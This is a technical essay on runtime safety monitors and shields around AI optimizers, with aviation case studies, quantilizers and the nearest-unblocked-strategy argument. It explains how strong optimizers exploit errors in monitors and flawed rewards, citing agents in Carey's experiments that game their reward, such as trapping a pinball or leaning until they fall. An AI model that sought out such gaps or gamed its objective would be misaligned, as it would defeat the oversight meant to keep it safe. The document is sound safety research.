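Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both aircraft had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing had added so that the aircraft would handle acceptably at high angles of attack. It did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, and on each flight that sensor read much too high.

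MCAS could also act repeatedly. Each movement of the stabilizer was limited, but MCAS could start another a few seconds after the pilots corrected the last one. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew had never read about it. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once for each high reading, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

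None of these were Simplex systems. MCAS did not check a proposed action or switch to a fallback with a proven recoverable set. The Airbus protections are closer to a safety filter, since they limit what a pilot can command, but they are part of the ordinary flight controls and do not surround an unverified optimizer. The accidents are therefore evidence about the premises of the Simplex theorem, not evidence that the theorem is wrong. A monitor that misjudges the state can replace a safe action with a dangerous one, and the mistake is harder to correct the more authority the monitor has.

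The designers of Auto GCAS worried that faulty inputs could make the system cause a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation system that could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. To prevent this, Auto GCAS runs hardware and software checks on its inputs and remains inactive if a supporting subsystem fails. Navigation receivers use a related technique to check satellite signals. They take more measurements than they need to calculate a position and test whether the extra ones agree with the rest.

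Such checks reduce the danger, but when the sensors disagree, a safety layer that intervenes may still cause a crash, as MCAS did, and one that doesn't intervene leaves the optimizer flying without protection. Auto GCAS doesn't intervene in this case because it can rely on a pilot, and the X-62A can hand control to one. A machine with an untrusted optimizer and nobody on board needs a fallback that stays safe with degraded sensors, which is much harder to build than Auto GCAS's roll and 5 g pull.

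### What these records imply for stronger optimizers

The guarantee holds for an optimizer of any strength as long as the model and measurements are right, so flight records are useful mainly for checking those two things. Flight records have revealed errors that no proof would have found, such as the response lag on the X-62A.

Flight tests check the premises only in the conditions the aircraft has flown in, and there have been few tests. If the 14 Guardrails scenarios were independent samples of the same kind of challenge, 14 successes would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 19%. Demonstrating a failure rate of one per billion hours by flying alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Engineers must therefore rely on analysis for most of their confidence, even when the flight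 record is good.

A stronger optimizer would also spend more time near the conditions that trigger the safety layer. Most pilots stay well away from the ground and may never trigger Auto GCAS in their careers. Suppose errors in the terrain map would defeat the recovery in one of every 10,000 takeovers. In a fleet where pilots cause a few dozen takeovers, the flaw would almost certainly stay hidden. An optimizer rewarded for flying low that relied on the safety layer to pull it up 100 times per flight would encounter the flaw about once in 100 flights by chance alone.

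Of the cases in these records, the pilot who attacked Guardrails comes closest to such an optimizer, and the altitude and airspace limits held. But the pilot followed the test team's planned instructions and pushed at the limits in the obvious directions. The scenarios did not include a search for the states in which the simplified model was most wrong.

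## Why engineers leave the optimizer unrestricted

Engineers who build runtime safety layers seldom try to make the optimizer optimize less. The usual case for this custom has three premises:

- The safety guarantee covers every controller, so a stronger optimizer does not weaken it.
- A small monitor costs less to verify than a large controller, and its proof survives changes to the controller.
- Once the safe set is correct, restricting the optimizer further costs performance and adds nothing to the proof.

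Together, these premises let engineers handle safety and performance separately. The safety layer is responsible only for safety, so the optimizer is free to pursue every other goal. Hobbs and colleagues present this separation as a way to avoid the usual trade-off between safety and performance.

### A guarantee for every controller

The inductive proof behind an absolute safety layer does not depend on the optimizer's skill. It covers even a controller that is trying to cause an accident, and a controller pursuing some other goal cannot be worse than that, however hard it optimizes. Könighofer and colleagues observe that formal methods usually treat an AI system as a black box whose actions might be adversarial.

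The main objection is that this reasoning covers only absolute safety. If a probabilistic shield checks one step at a time, the small risks it permits can add up to more than the overall limit, so the guarantee depends on the optimizer's objective.

The proof that a shield works can also depend on how the optimizer explores, and occasional random actions can make it easier. If a drone must eventually reach its destination, a shield can keep it from straying so far that it lacks the charge to get there, but the drone could still shuttle to and from its charger for ever. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that blocking such dead ends is enough under certain assumptions, for example that the agent occasionally acts at random and so eventually tries every permitted action. Without such an assumption, the shield has to force the drone towards its destination at some point, and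 it may do so too early, because the drone might have gone there unprompted.

### A monitor that is cheaper to verify

According to Hobbs and colleagues, verification techniques have historically lagged behind new control methods by years or decades. A safety layer shortens this delay because engineers can verify it without analysing the optimizer's performance goals, and verifying it takes no more work when the optimizer becomes more complex.

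Computing a shield takes more work as the environment becomes more complex. If a model of one factory machine has three states (idle, working and broken down), a model of ten independent machines has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states, and a model of 20 has about 3.5 billion. Instead of computing the whole shield in advance, Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that analyses only the next few steps while the system runs. This analysis has no guaranteed time limit, so the method suits only agents that can safely wait for an answer.

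Hobbs and colleagues note that a safety layer also adds expense and complexity, requires more evidence for certification, and introduces more parts that can fail and more openings for a cyberattack. They also ask who checks the safety layer itself. Advocates of Simplex answer that simple switching rules and fallbacks planned in advance are easy to verify. This answer is convincing when a few variables determine safety, as with a car approaching a wall, but less so when the monitor must model nearly as much of the world as the optimizer does.

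### Blocking as little as possible

Supervisory control theory makes precise the idea that a safety layer should block as little as possible. Ramadge and Wonham (1987) developed the theory in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* for systems that change through separate events, such as factories and communication networks. A supervisor watches the events and can disable some of them. It cannot prevent others, called uncontrollable events, such as a machine breakdown or the loss of a data packet. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that shielding fits this framework, with the shield as the supervisor.

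Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), illustrate the theory with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door admits only one of the animals, and all but one work in a single direction:

| Animal | Starts in | Doors |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Room 2 | 2→0, 0→1, 1→2, 0→3, 3→4, 4→0, and 1↔3, which the supervisor cannot close |
| Mouse | Room 4 | 4→3, 3→0, 0→4, 0→2, 2→1, 1→0 |

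The animals must never be in the same room, and it must always remain possible for both to return to their starting rooms.

Suppose the cat has moved to room 0 and the mouse wants to go from room 4 to room 3. The move would trap both animals, even though they would not meet immediately. The mouse could leave room 3 only by entering room 0, where the cat is. The cat could go either directly to room 3 or to room 1, from which the door that the supervisor cannot close leads to room 3. To keep them apart, the supervisor would have to hold both animals where they are forever, so they could never return to their starting rooms. It must therefore keep the mouse in room 4 whenever the cat is away from room 2 and, for similar reasons, keep the cat in room 2 whenever the mouse is away from room 4.

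Within these limits, the cat may wander through rooms 0, 1, 2 and 3 while the mouse waits, or the mouse may go round rooms 3, 0 and 4 while the cat waits. Six of the 25 combinations of rooms remain reachable. A supervisor that never let either animal move, or that released only the cat, would also obey both rules. The supervisor described here is maximally permissive, meaning it allows every sequence of moves that any acceptable supervisor would allow.

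Such a supervisor exists because acceptable behaviours can be combined. Let L be the set of event sequences the system can produce, and K a set of sequences the designer would accept. K is controllable if no uncontrollable event can take the system outside it. More exactly, if the system has followed the beginning of a sequence in K and L allows an uncontrollable event next, the extended sequence is also the beginning of a sequence in K.

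If two sets are controllable, their union is too, because any beginning found in the union comes from one of the two sets, and that set already covers the uncontrollable events that could follow. Combining all the controllable sets within the designer's rules therefore gives a single largest one, which Ramadge and Wonham call the "minimally restrictive" solution. Wonham and Ramadge's *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* gives a procedure for computing it by repeated reduction, much as the safe-set calculation for the robot's track repeatedly removes cells. For finite models with m and n states, the procedure needs at most mn rounds.

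If a supervisor already permits all acceptable behaviour and nothing else, restricting the optimizer as well can remove only acceptable behaviour. This does not strengthen the proof, and it may lower the best achievable reward but cannot raise it, because a maximum over fewer options is never higher.

### When a further restriction might be worthwhile

Restricting an agent need not reduce its performance. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) proves that a supervisor can narrow what an agent explores while keeping the best policy available, provided that the supervisor can disable every action. Restrictions can also help an agent that has limited time to learn. In the windy drone demonstration, agents behind moderately strict shields earned more reward than the unshielded agent.

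The largest safe set may also not exist or be impossible to compute. Ramadge and Wonham report that some versions of their theory with communication delays or simultaneous events have no single best solution. *More on Maximally Permissive Similarity Control of Discrete Event Systems* (2024) shows that a known method for building a maximally permissive supervisor can fail when one event has infinitely many possible outcomes. For systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, Könighofer and colleagues point out that no algorithm can compute maximally permissive enforcement in general. Engineers then use a smaller set, which blocks some safe actions.

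Permissiveness matters more when an interruption does more harm. An unnecessary recovery by Auto GCAS may spoil a fighter pilot's mission, so its designers kept false alarms very rare. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where failing to notice a person in the doorway is dangerous but a false alarm does little harm because passengers can nearly always take the stairs.

The most serious objection is that restricting the optimizer can make the system safer even when it adds nothing to a proof. If the model is wrong, a less aggressive optimizer could be less likely to reach the states where the error matters.

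### Measures that do restrict the controller

Designers do constrain controllers in other ways, but most of these measures limit what a system may do and still let it search as hard as it can for the best remaining option.

The most common in reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe as the prevalent formalism for safe learning. It adds a cost to the usual reward. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π and C(π) its expected total cost, the agent must

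maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is a limit that the designer sets. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which earns 10 and has a 20% chance of a collision, or a slow route, which earns 6 and has none. The designer allows a collision risk of 5%. The best policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time, for an average reward of 7 and a risk of exactly 5%.

This policy is random, but it is not a soft optimizer. It randomizes because only a random policy can use the whole allowance, whereas a quantilizer randomizes to avoid always choosing the top-rated action. A constrained agent optimizes right up to the limit, which usually applies only on average. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, designers often leave constraints that must hold at every step to an external safety filter.

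Many algorithms solve the constrained problem by subtracting a penalty of λ per unit of cost from the reward. With λ fixed, the agent maximizes the adjusted reward r − λc, where r and c are the reward and cost of each step. After each round of training, the algorithm raises λ if the policy exceeded the limit and lowers it if the policy stayed below the limit. For the robot, λ settles at 20 per collision, where the two routes have the same total adjusted reward.

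Penalties in the reward work the same way, except that the designer chooses their size. With a penalty of 19 the robot always takes the fast route, and with a penalty of 21 it never does. This helps explain why Hobbs and colleagues consider safety penalties hard to weight properly. A penalty changes the agent's goal but doesn't weaken its optimization, and provides no guarantees during operation.

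Limits on actuators, the motors and other parts that carry out commands, bound the physical effect of each action. A robot arm may have a maximum torque because exceeding it even once could cause permanent damage. The simplest limiter replaces a command u with max(−1, min(1, u)), which leaves commands between −1 and 1 unchanged and sets any others to the nearest limit. The controller can still search as thoroughly as before for the best command in that range. Such limits can reduce safety if they also apply to the fallback. A car limited to half its braking force needs twice the distance to stop, so its safe set shrinks.

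A reference governor acts earlier, on the target the controller receives. If an operator orders an aircraft to climb 1,000 metres at once, the governor might pass on a series of smaller climbs that the autopilot can follow without breaking a limit. The controller still pursues the modified target at full strength. Hobbs and colleagues treat governors as a separate approach from runtime assurance because governors do not check the controller's output. A governor also has to predict how the controller and the machine will respond together, so engineers can no longer prove safety without analysing the controller.

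An older survey by García and Fernández, summarized by Kushwaha and colleagues, suggests that this pattern is general. It divides safe reinforcement learning into methods that change what the agent optimizes and methods that change how it explores. The first group includes agents that maximize the worst possible return or give extra weight to bad outcomes. These agents are cautious, but each still looks for the best policy by its own measure. The claim that engineers rarely limit how hard a system optimizes holds up fairly well, although they often limit the system's options and change its goals.

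### Choosing a simpler controller

Engineers sometimes avoid a powerful optimizer altogether. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller would meet the requirements and testing or exhaustive verification can provide enough confidence in it. They also tell designers to ask whether a failure would threaten safety or the mission, because if it wouldn't, the extra layer may add needless complexity. Runtime assurance suits critical systems in which only a complex controller can do the job and engineers cannot certify that controller by ordinary means.

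This advice considerably qualifies the practice of leaving the optimizer unrestricted. Engineers do so after deciding that they need a powerful optimizer, and that decision is itself a check on optimization. Even then, Hobbs and colleagues want some confidence in the main controller.

### A custom shaped by the choice of problems

The practice of leaving the optimizer unrestricted may reflect the problems engineers choose to work on more than any discovery about optimization. Könighofer and colleagues observe that most formal methods require a model, while most AI methods try to do without one. They give the example of a robot that has to touch a person, where the contact is hard to model and even safety is hard to define mathematically. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* likewise warns that shielding needs a problem that people understand well and can state precisely. Provable safety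 layers are therefore most common where the physics is well known, as in aircraft and vehicles.

Engineers can build a provable safety layer only when they have a good model, and in those cases softening the optimizer gains little, so they have no reason to try it. Whatever they do when the model is poor does not appear in this literature. Because of this selection, the literature would show engineers leaving the optimizer unrestricted whether or not softer optimization is useful.

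Hobbs and colleagues' reasons for the growing popularity of runtime assurance fit this explanation. They mention autonomous machines working near people, controllers too complex to verify, the wish to update software quickly, faster computers and better filters. None of these reasons is that strong optimization has been found harmless.

When the model was partly wrong, engineers usually changed the safety layer and left the optimizer alone, which is some evidence on the other side. Jäger and colleagues made their monitor look further ahead when their delivery robot strayed from its path. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Fisac and others that measures disturbances during operation and adjusts the safety layer to match, although a sudden increase in disturbances can make the system temporarily unsafe. Fulton and Platzer's method goes further and also lets the learner choose actions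 that the monitor would otherwise forbid, once the environment visibly departs from the model. The reasoning is that the proof no longer applies, so there is less reason to enforce its rules.

These engineers could have restrained the optimizer and chose not to, which suggests they preferred to leave it unrestricted. But they had usable models of most of the system and could often describe the errors as disturbances of limited size, so their choices are weak evidence about settings where nobody can list what might go wrong.

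A direct test would put the same flawed safety layer around a full-strength optimizer and a softened one, then compare how often each causes an accident. The main shielding and Simplex experiments instead compared agents with and without a safety layer, or one safety layer with another.

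## How a strong optimizer exploits errors in the monitor

If the monitor's model has an error, the optimizer's strength matters again, because a strong optimizer may reach the misjudged situations far more often than a weak one would. This can happen even if the optimizer doesn't intend harm, since those situations can also be the ones that score highest on its objective.

### A wet road

The Simplex monitor for a car approaching a wall at 20 m/s is designed for brakes that deliver 5 m/s². It lets the car coast at 42 m from the wall and triggers full braking a tenth of a second later, at 40 m, which is just enough distance to stop on a dry road. On a wet road the same brakes might deliver only 4 m/s², and the car would need 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m to stop.

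An optimizer rewarded for arriving sooner will drive at full speed for as long as the monitor allows. On the wet road it reaches the 40 m mark at full speed, the fallback brakes, and the car hits the wall at about 9 m/s (32 km/h). The monitor can soon detect that the car is slowing too little, but it can't apply anything stronger than full braking. With the same brakes, road and monitor, a driver who habitually starts braking at 60 m stops 10 m short of the wall.

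The driver's habit is safe for any braking rate above about 3.3 m/s², although nobody designed it as a safety margin. On dry roads its only effect is a slower trip, and both controllers would pass a safety test there. An optimizer would learn to brake earlier if it trained on wet roads and lost reward for crashing, but training in a simulator with dry-road brakes would give it no incentive to do so.

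### Selecting for the monitor's mistakes

The car encounters the error just by driving up to the boundary. An optimizer that compares many plans can also select the few that the monitor misjudges.

Suppose an optimizer can choose among a million plans, of which 1,000 are harmful. The monitor passes every harmless plan and catches 99% of the harmful ones, so 10 harmful plans and 999,000 harmless ones pass. A random choice among the passing plans is harmful about once in 100,000 times. But if those 10 plans also score highest on the optimizer's objective, an optimizer that examines every passing plan and takes the best will always pick a harmful one.

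Weaker searches fall in between. The table shows the risk for an optimizer that picks the best plan from a random sample of those that pass.

| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | about 10% |
| 100,000 | about 65% |
| all 999,010 | 100% |

A better monitor reduces the risk from a weak optimizer much more than the risk from a strong one. If the monitor missed 0.1% of harmful plans instead of 1%, only one harmful plan would pass. The risk from a random choice would fall tenfold, to one in a million, but the full search would still find that plan.

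All this assumes that the harmful plans score highest. If scores were unrelated to harm, a full search would be no more dangerous than a random choice. In practice they are probably related, because people mostly write safety rules against tempting actions, such as driving close to the wall to save time. A model that is wrong about a plan's danger may also be wrong about its benefit. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze in which a faulty model lets an agent pass through a wall. The impossible route takes three steps and the real one takes seven, so the error makes the bad plan look better.

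*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that plan with learned models, describes the same mechanism. A planner searches over candidate actions and favours those with the best predictions, which amplifies errors that make an action look better than it is. The survey concludes that a plan's predicted cost can be within a limit when its real cost isn't.

### Learned estimates of danger

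An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated safety cost tends to underestimate that action's cost, even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose two actions both have a true safety cost of 10, and the estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate will be 8 three times out of four, so the estimate for the chosen action averages 9. With ten such actions the average is almost exactly 8, so the underestimate grows as the agent compares more options.

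*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) looked for this bias in two standard algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning. Both train a "cost critic", a neural network that estimates how much future cost the agent's actions will incur. When the agent exceeds its cost limit, the algorithms adjust its policy towards actions with low estimated costs, and therefore towards actions whose costs the critic underestimates. In several environments, the critics' estimates were consistently and significantly lower than the true costs, calculated by averaging over 1,000 episodes under the agent's current policy.

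Some high-reward actions that broke the limit therefore looked safe, and the agents chose them. Gao and colleagues consider this a key reason such agents violate their constraints so often during training. Their remedy stores unsafe states the agent has visited and raises the estimated danger of similar ones. This greatly reduced violations while keeping rewards comparable. The remedy changes the estimate of danger but not the optimizer's strength, as did most of the repairs engineers made to their safety layers when a model proved wrong.

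A cost critic guides the optimizer from within and is not a verified monitor, so these results apply most directly to safety layers with learned parts. *FAITH* (2026) trains such a layer for systems with too many dimensions for an exact calculation. The optimizer's reward contains no safety term, and a learned filter corrects the optimizer's proposals. The paper proves a result about an exact filter but states that this doesn't guarantee the safety of the learned filter, which only approximates the exact one. If the learned filter wrongly passes a high-reward action, nothing in the reward discourages the optimizer from repeating it. *FAITH* partly addresses this by continuing to train the filter as the optimizer changes, using a store of past experience that includes unsafe and nearly unsafe moments.

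Exactly computed shields can have a similar problem if their probabilities are estimated from data. In experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, when shields built from simple estimates broke the safety limit, the agents behind them often earned high rewards, for example in Pacman. An operator who watched only the reward would have missed these violations. The experiments don't show how much of the extra risk came from the agents' optimization, because they didn't test an agent that optimized less strongly behind the same shields.

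### How common exploitable errors are

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a model can be wrong and still never mislead an optimizer. It calls a model exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π is better in reality but π′ is better according to the model. Write J for a policy's true expected return and Ĵ for the return the model predicts. Then the model is exploitable if

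J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The paper proves that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable when the agent can adjust its action probabilities continuously. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly despite their errors, and cases where all policies are equally good. The theorem still holds when only policies close to the best are considered. The proof compares the directions in which J and Ĵ increase. Unless these directions are always the same, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

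The theorem shows that a misleading pair of policies exists, but the difference between them may be trivial. The paper therefore also considers only disagreements larger than a chosen amount ε, where each of J and Ĵ prefers its own favourite by more than ε. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for any single step, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. Such disagreements are impossible if the agent's effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

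H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1 and an error of 1%, H is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01% raises H to 101 steps, so making the model a hundred times as accurate lets the agent plan only about nine times as far ahead.

These results concern rankings, while a monitor has to separate safe actions from unsafe ones. A monitor with a good margin can rank many actions wrongly without passing a dangerous one. The theorem also covers only finite sets of states and actions. It gives reason to expect errors that an optimizer could exploit, but it doesn't show how often those errors would let an unsafe action through.

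*Dream-MPC* (2026) found little exploitation in one experiment. Its agent chooses actions by maximizing the return that a learned model predicts. On a task where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, predicted and actual returns differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. *Dream-MPC* suggests that the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step helped. This fits the formula for H, but the test covered only one task, and the paper notes that models of other environments may be less accurate.

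### Quantilizers

If the danger comes from selecting too hard among options the monitor may have misjudged, one response is to select less hard. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed a precise way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal and the danger it is meant to avoid. For example, a maximizer told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash, because nothing in its goal counts against one.

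A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a competent person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by its own objective and samples at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions the person might take.

The safety bound follows from how the quantilizer changes the probabilities. Let p(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and let Q(a) be its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

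Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a would cause, which is zero or positive. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution.

A 10% quantilizer thus causes at most 10 times the harm of the trusted distribution, and a 1% quantilizer at most 100 times. The bound holds even if nobody knows the function c, so it also covers harms that the designers never thought of.

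In the example with a million plans, let the trusted distribution be a random choice among the passing plans, so that it yields a harmful plan about once in 100,000 times. A quantilizer over the top 1% chooses at random from about 9,990 plans. Even if these include all 10 harmful plans, it picks one of them only about once in 1,000 times. Taking the best of 100 random plans has almost the same worst-case risk, because a harmful plan can be chosen only if it is in the sample, which happens about once in 1,000 times.

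Taylor also showed that no agent that satisfies the harm bound for every possible c gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer. Such an agent must satisfy the bound even when only one action is harmful, whichever action that is, so it can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Within that cap, an agent gets the highest expected score by giving the top-scoring actions as much probability as it can, which is what a quantilizer does.

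### What the bound assumes and costs

The bound multiplies the harm of the trusted distribution, so it is useful only if that harm is small. If trusted behaviour leads to disaster once in 100 times, the bound for a 1% quantilizer is 100%, which is no protection. According to MIRI, quantilizers also behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad effects. These effects may cancel out under the trusted distribution, making it harmless on average, but a quantilizer can keep most of the bad effects and lose the good ones.

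The loss in performance depends on how the scores are spread. If the passing plans have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, a quantilizer over the top 1% averages about 99.5, so it loses almost nothing. But if one harmless plan is worth 1,000, a maximizer would pick it every time, whereas the quantilizer would pick it about once in 10,000 times. Soft optimization loses the most when the value lies in rare, unusual solutions, which are often the reason for using a powerful optimizer.

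The protection also weakens over many steps. Suppose a door has a six-digit code and the trusted behaviour is to press six digits at random, which opens the door one time in a million. A 10% quantilizer that chooses each digit separately always picks its top-ranked digit, so it always opens the door if its objective ranks the correct digits highest. A quantilizer that ranks whole codes and samples once from the top 10% opens it at most once in 100,000 tries. Each separate choice can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by 1/q, so n choices can multiply it by (1/q)ⁿ. The total harm is still at most 1/q times the trusted total if the harms of separate steps add up, but it can be greater if a harm requires a particular combination of steps.

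The car's monitor decides ten times per second, so a quantilizer applied to each decision separately would soon have no useful bound for the whole journey. To keep a useful bound, it would have to rank entire journeys, and complicated tasks have too many possibilities to rank. The *Quantilization* page on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the LessWrong forum, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

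If the monitor is exact, soft optimization adds no protection against the harms that the monitor's specification covers, because the monitor already blocks every plan that would cause them. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, under standard conditions, an agent converges on the best safe policy if it trains behind a filter that prevents every violation and otherwise interferes as little as possible. The case for soft optimization therefore depends on errors in the monitor or harms that its specification omits.

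### A test with flawed rewards

An early experiment compared full and soft optimization directly, with a flawed reward in place of a flawed monitor. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, noted that learning systems had long exploited such flaws. For example, simulated swimmers gained free energy from errors in the way the simulator handled collisions. Carey then built three tasks in which the agent's reward differed from what the designer wanted:

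| Task | What the designer wanted | What earned the reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the finish quickly | Being further to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Travel forwards without falling | Leaning forwards | Leaned forwards and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score without a known trick | The game's score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

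The quantilizers learned from between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations per task. Carey ranked the demonstrations by the flawed reward and trained the agents to imitate only the top fraction. In all three tasks, the maximizer earned a high reward but did badly by the designer's measure, and the quantilizers did better by that measure.

A quantilizer trained on the top 1% of demonstrations clearly beat plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Most of the quantilizers' advantage over the maximizer may therefore have come simply from copying people.

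Carey also examined when quantilizers have the best guarantee. Suppose the true reward is the written reward plus a hidden part, which lowers the demonstrators' reward by at most k on average. If the hidden part can only subtract, a quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average written reward minus k/q. If the hidden part can subtract only a limited amount but add any amount, either pure maximization or pure imitation has a better guarantee. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee. Many algorithms instead maximize a weighted sum of reward and similarity to demonstrations. Carey showed that this can lead to losses of any size, because it doesn't cap the probability of each action.

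### Aiming for a target

Aspiration-based designs instead restrict the optimizer by giving it a target rather than something to maximize. For example, a delivery robot might have to average 30 deliveries a day. Requiring at least 30 would not be enough, because the robot could still make as many as possible.

In a simple version, the agent uses its model to calculate the highest and lowest totals it can achieve from each state. As long as the target lies between them, it can pick one action that would overshoot the target and another that would undershoot it, then randomize between them so that the average total equals the target. It updates the target after each step and repeats.

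Many policies usually meet the target, so the designer can prefer safe ones. The target alone offers little protection. For example, a heating system that must average 20 °C could alternate between 0 and 40 °C. The calculation also relies on the agent's model, so an error in the model can make the agent miss the target. These designs remove the incentive to push a quantity to its extreme, but the target alone does not bound unforeseen harm the way a quantilizer does.

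### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, has argued that blocking bad actions one at a time will keep failing. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of an AI that maximizes human happiness and plans to give people heroin. Each time the programmers block a plan, the AI switches to the closest available substitute. When they forbid heroin, it turns to cocaine. When they forbid it to administer drugs by force, it plans to pay people to do so, and later to advertise.

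The argument has three premises:

1. The system searches for actions that serve a goal, so when its favourite is blocked, it is likely to find a similar action that serves the goal in the same way.
2. The domain is so rich that designers can't be sure of describing every relevant alternative.
3. The system has no complete description of what people value in that domain, so it doesn't reject the substitute itself.

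The first premise holds for most optimizers that engineers put behind shields. If the robot earns a reward for every turn that ends in cell 3, and the designer forbids only the move to the right from there, the robot may stand still in cell 3. A gust can then carry it into cell 4, where it may fall whatever it does. Arbital points out that people behave similarly when they obey the letter of a law but not its spirit. The premise is weaker for a system that mostly imitates, because it will rarely produce a substitute that nobody has demonstrated.

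The second premise is false for the robot's track. A shield there checks every action in every cell, not just a list of forbidden moves, so it blocks standing still in cell 3 as well as moving right. Arbital makes an exception for noughts and crosses, where a designer can examine every square, and recommends that an AI choose from approved strategies instead of from everything not yet forbidden. A computed shield comes close to this as long as its list of outcomes is complete, but the second premise holds for any outcomes the list omits.

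Whether the third premise holds depends on the safety property. For a car, "never touch the wall" may describe the relevant harm completely. In chess, a program can recognize a win exactly, so nobody has to keep adding rules about which positions count as good. "Make people happy, but not with drugs" has no such exact test, so people would have to keep adding rules. A specification can also define one harm exactly and omit others. For example, a car that never touches the wall might still brake so hard that it injures its passengers.

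In a comment on the page, someone named Paul agrees that maximizing a goal while excluding a list of bad solutions looks hopeless, but expects that reasonable designers will therefore not build such systems. Yudkowsky responds that advanced agents will probably maximize something over a rich set of options at some point, even if their designers intended otherwise. They disagree largely about which systems people will build. The page's argument is strong against a safety layer that consists of patches to known failures, and weak against one that comes from a complete model and an exact specification.

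### Strengthening the monitor instead

Engineers usually respond to these dangers by improving the monitor, most simply by widening its margins. If the car's monitor assumes brakes of 4 m/s², it stops allowing the car to coast at 52 m, and the car stays safe on the wet road. But the optimizer now drives up to the new boundary. On ice, where the brakes might deliver 2 m/s², the car would hit the wall at about 14 m/s. The driver who brakes at 60 m would crash there too, at nearly 13 m/s. A margin covers errors only up to its own size, and it makes the car brake earlier than necessary on dry roads.

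Worst-case models, such as the probability intervals behind the robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, set the margin more systematically. The optimizer gains nothing from errors inside the intervals, because the shield already uses the worst case within them. These models don't help with outcomes they leave out. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and drove on. If the model included every imaginable outcome, the monitor could not allow any action.

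Designers can also search for gaps before an optimizer finds them, for example by training a second optimizer to cause accidents in a simulator. They can then use those accidents to find where the monitor's model needs correcting. Bhamidipaty and colleagues developed a related method for learned models. The model generates short imagined sequences of events, mostly in situations where several copies of it disagree, and a person chooses the more realistic of two sequences. The person must judge realism rather than success at the task, because someone judging success might prefer an agent that walks through a wall. In the experiments, a program with access to the true rules made these choices instead of a person.

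The tests used mazes of four sizes, with 1,600 judgements each. The share of individual moves that the model predicted correctly rose from 84–88% to 94–97%. The same number of judgements without the focus on disagreement raised it to only 90–93%. Even with that focus, 3–6% of the predictions were still wrong, and the copies can share a mistake without disagreeing about it. In the million-plan example, a search that found 9 of the 10 harmful plans would leave one available to the maximizer. A search for gaps protects well against an optimizer weaker than the search itself, but much less against a stronger one.

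Finally, the monitor can check its own assumptions during operation. A car could brake gently well before the wall, measure the grip of its tyres, and switch to the 52 m boundary if the road is wet. The check must come early, because a monitor that detects the wet road at 40 m can no longer stop the car in time. Even an early check has limits, since a grip measurement at 100 m won't detect a patch of ice at 30 m, and designers can only monitor assumptions they know they have made.

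### Soft optimization inside a shield

Engineers could combine the two approaches by letting a quantilizer choose among the plans that a monitor allows. The table gives the highest possible risk for each combination in the million-plan example.

| | Random choice | Quantilizer, top 1% | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.1% | 10% | 100% |
| Monitor that misses 1% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 100% |

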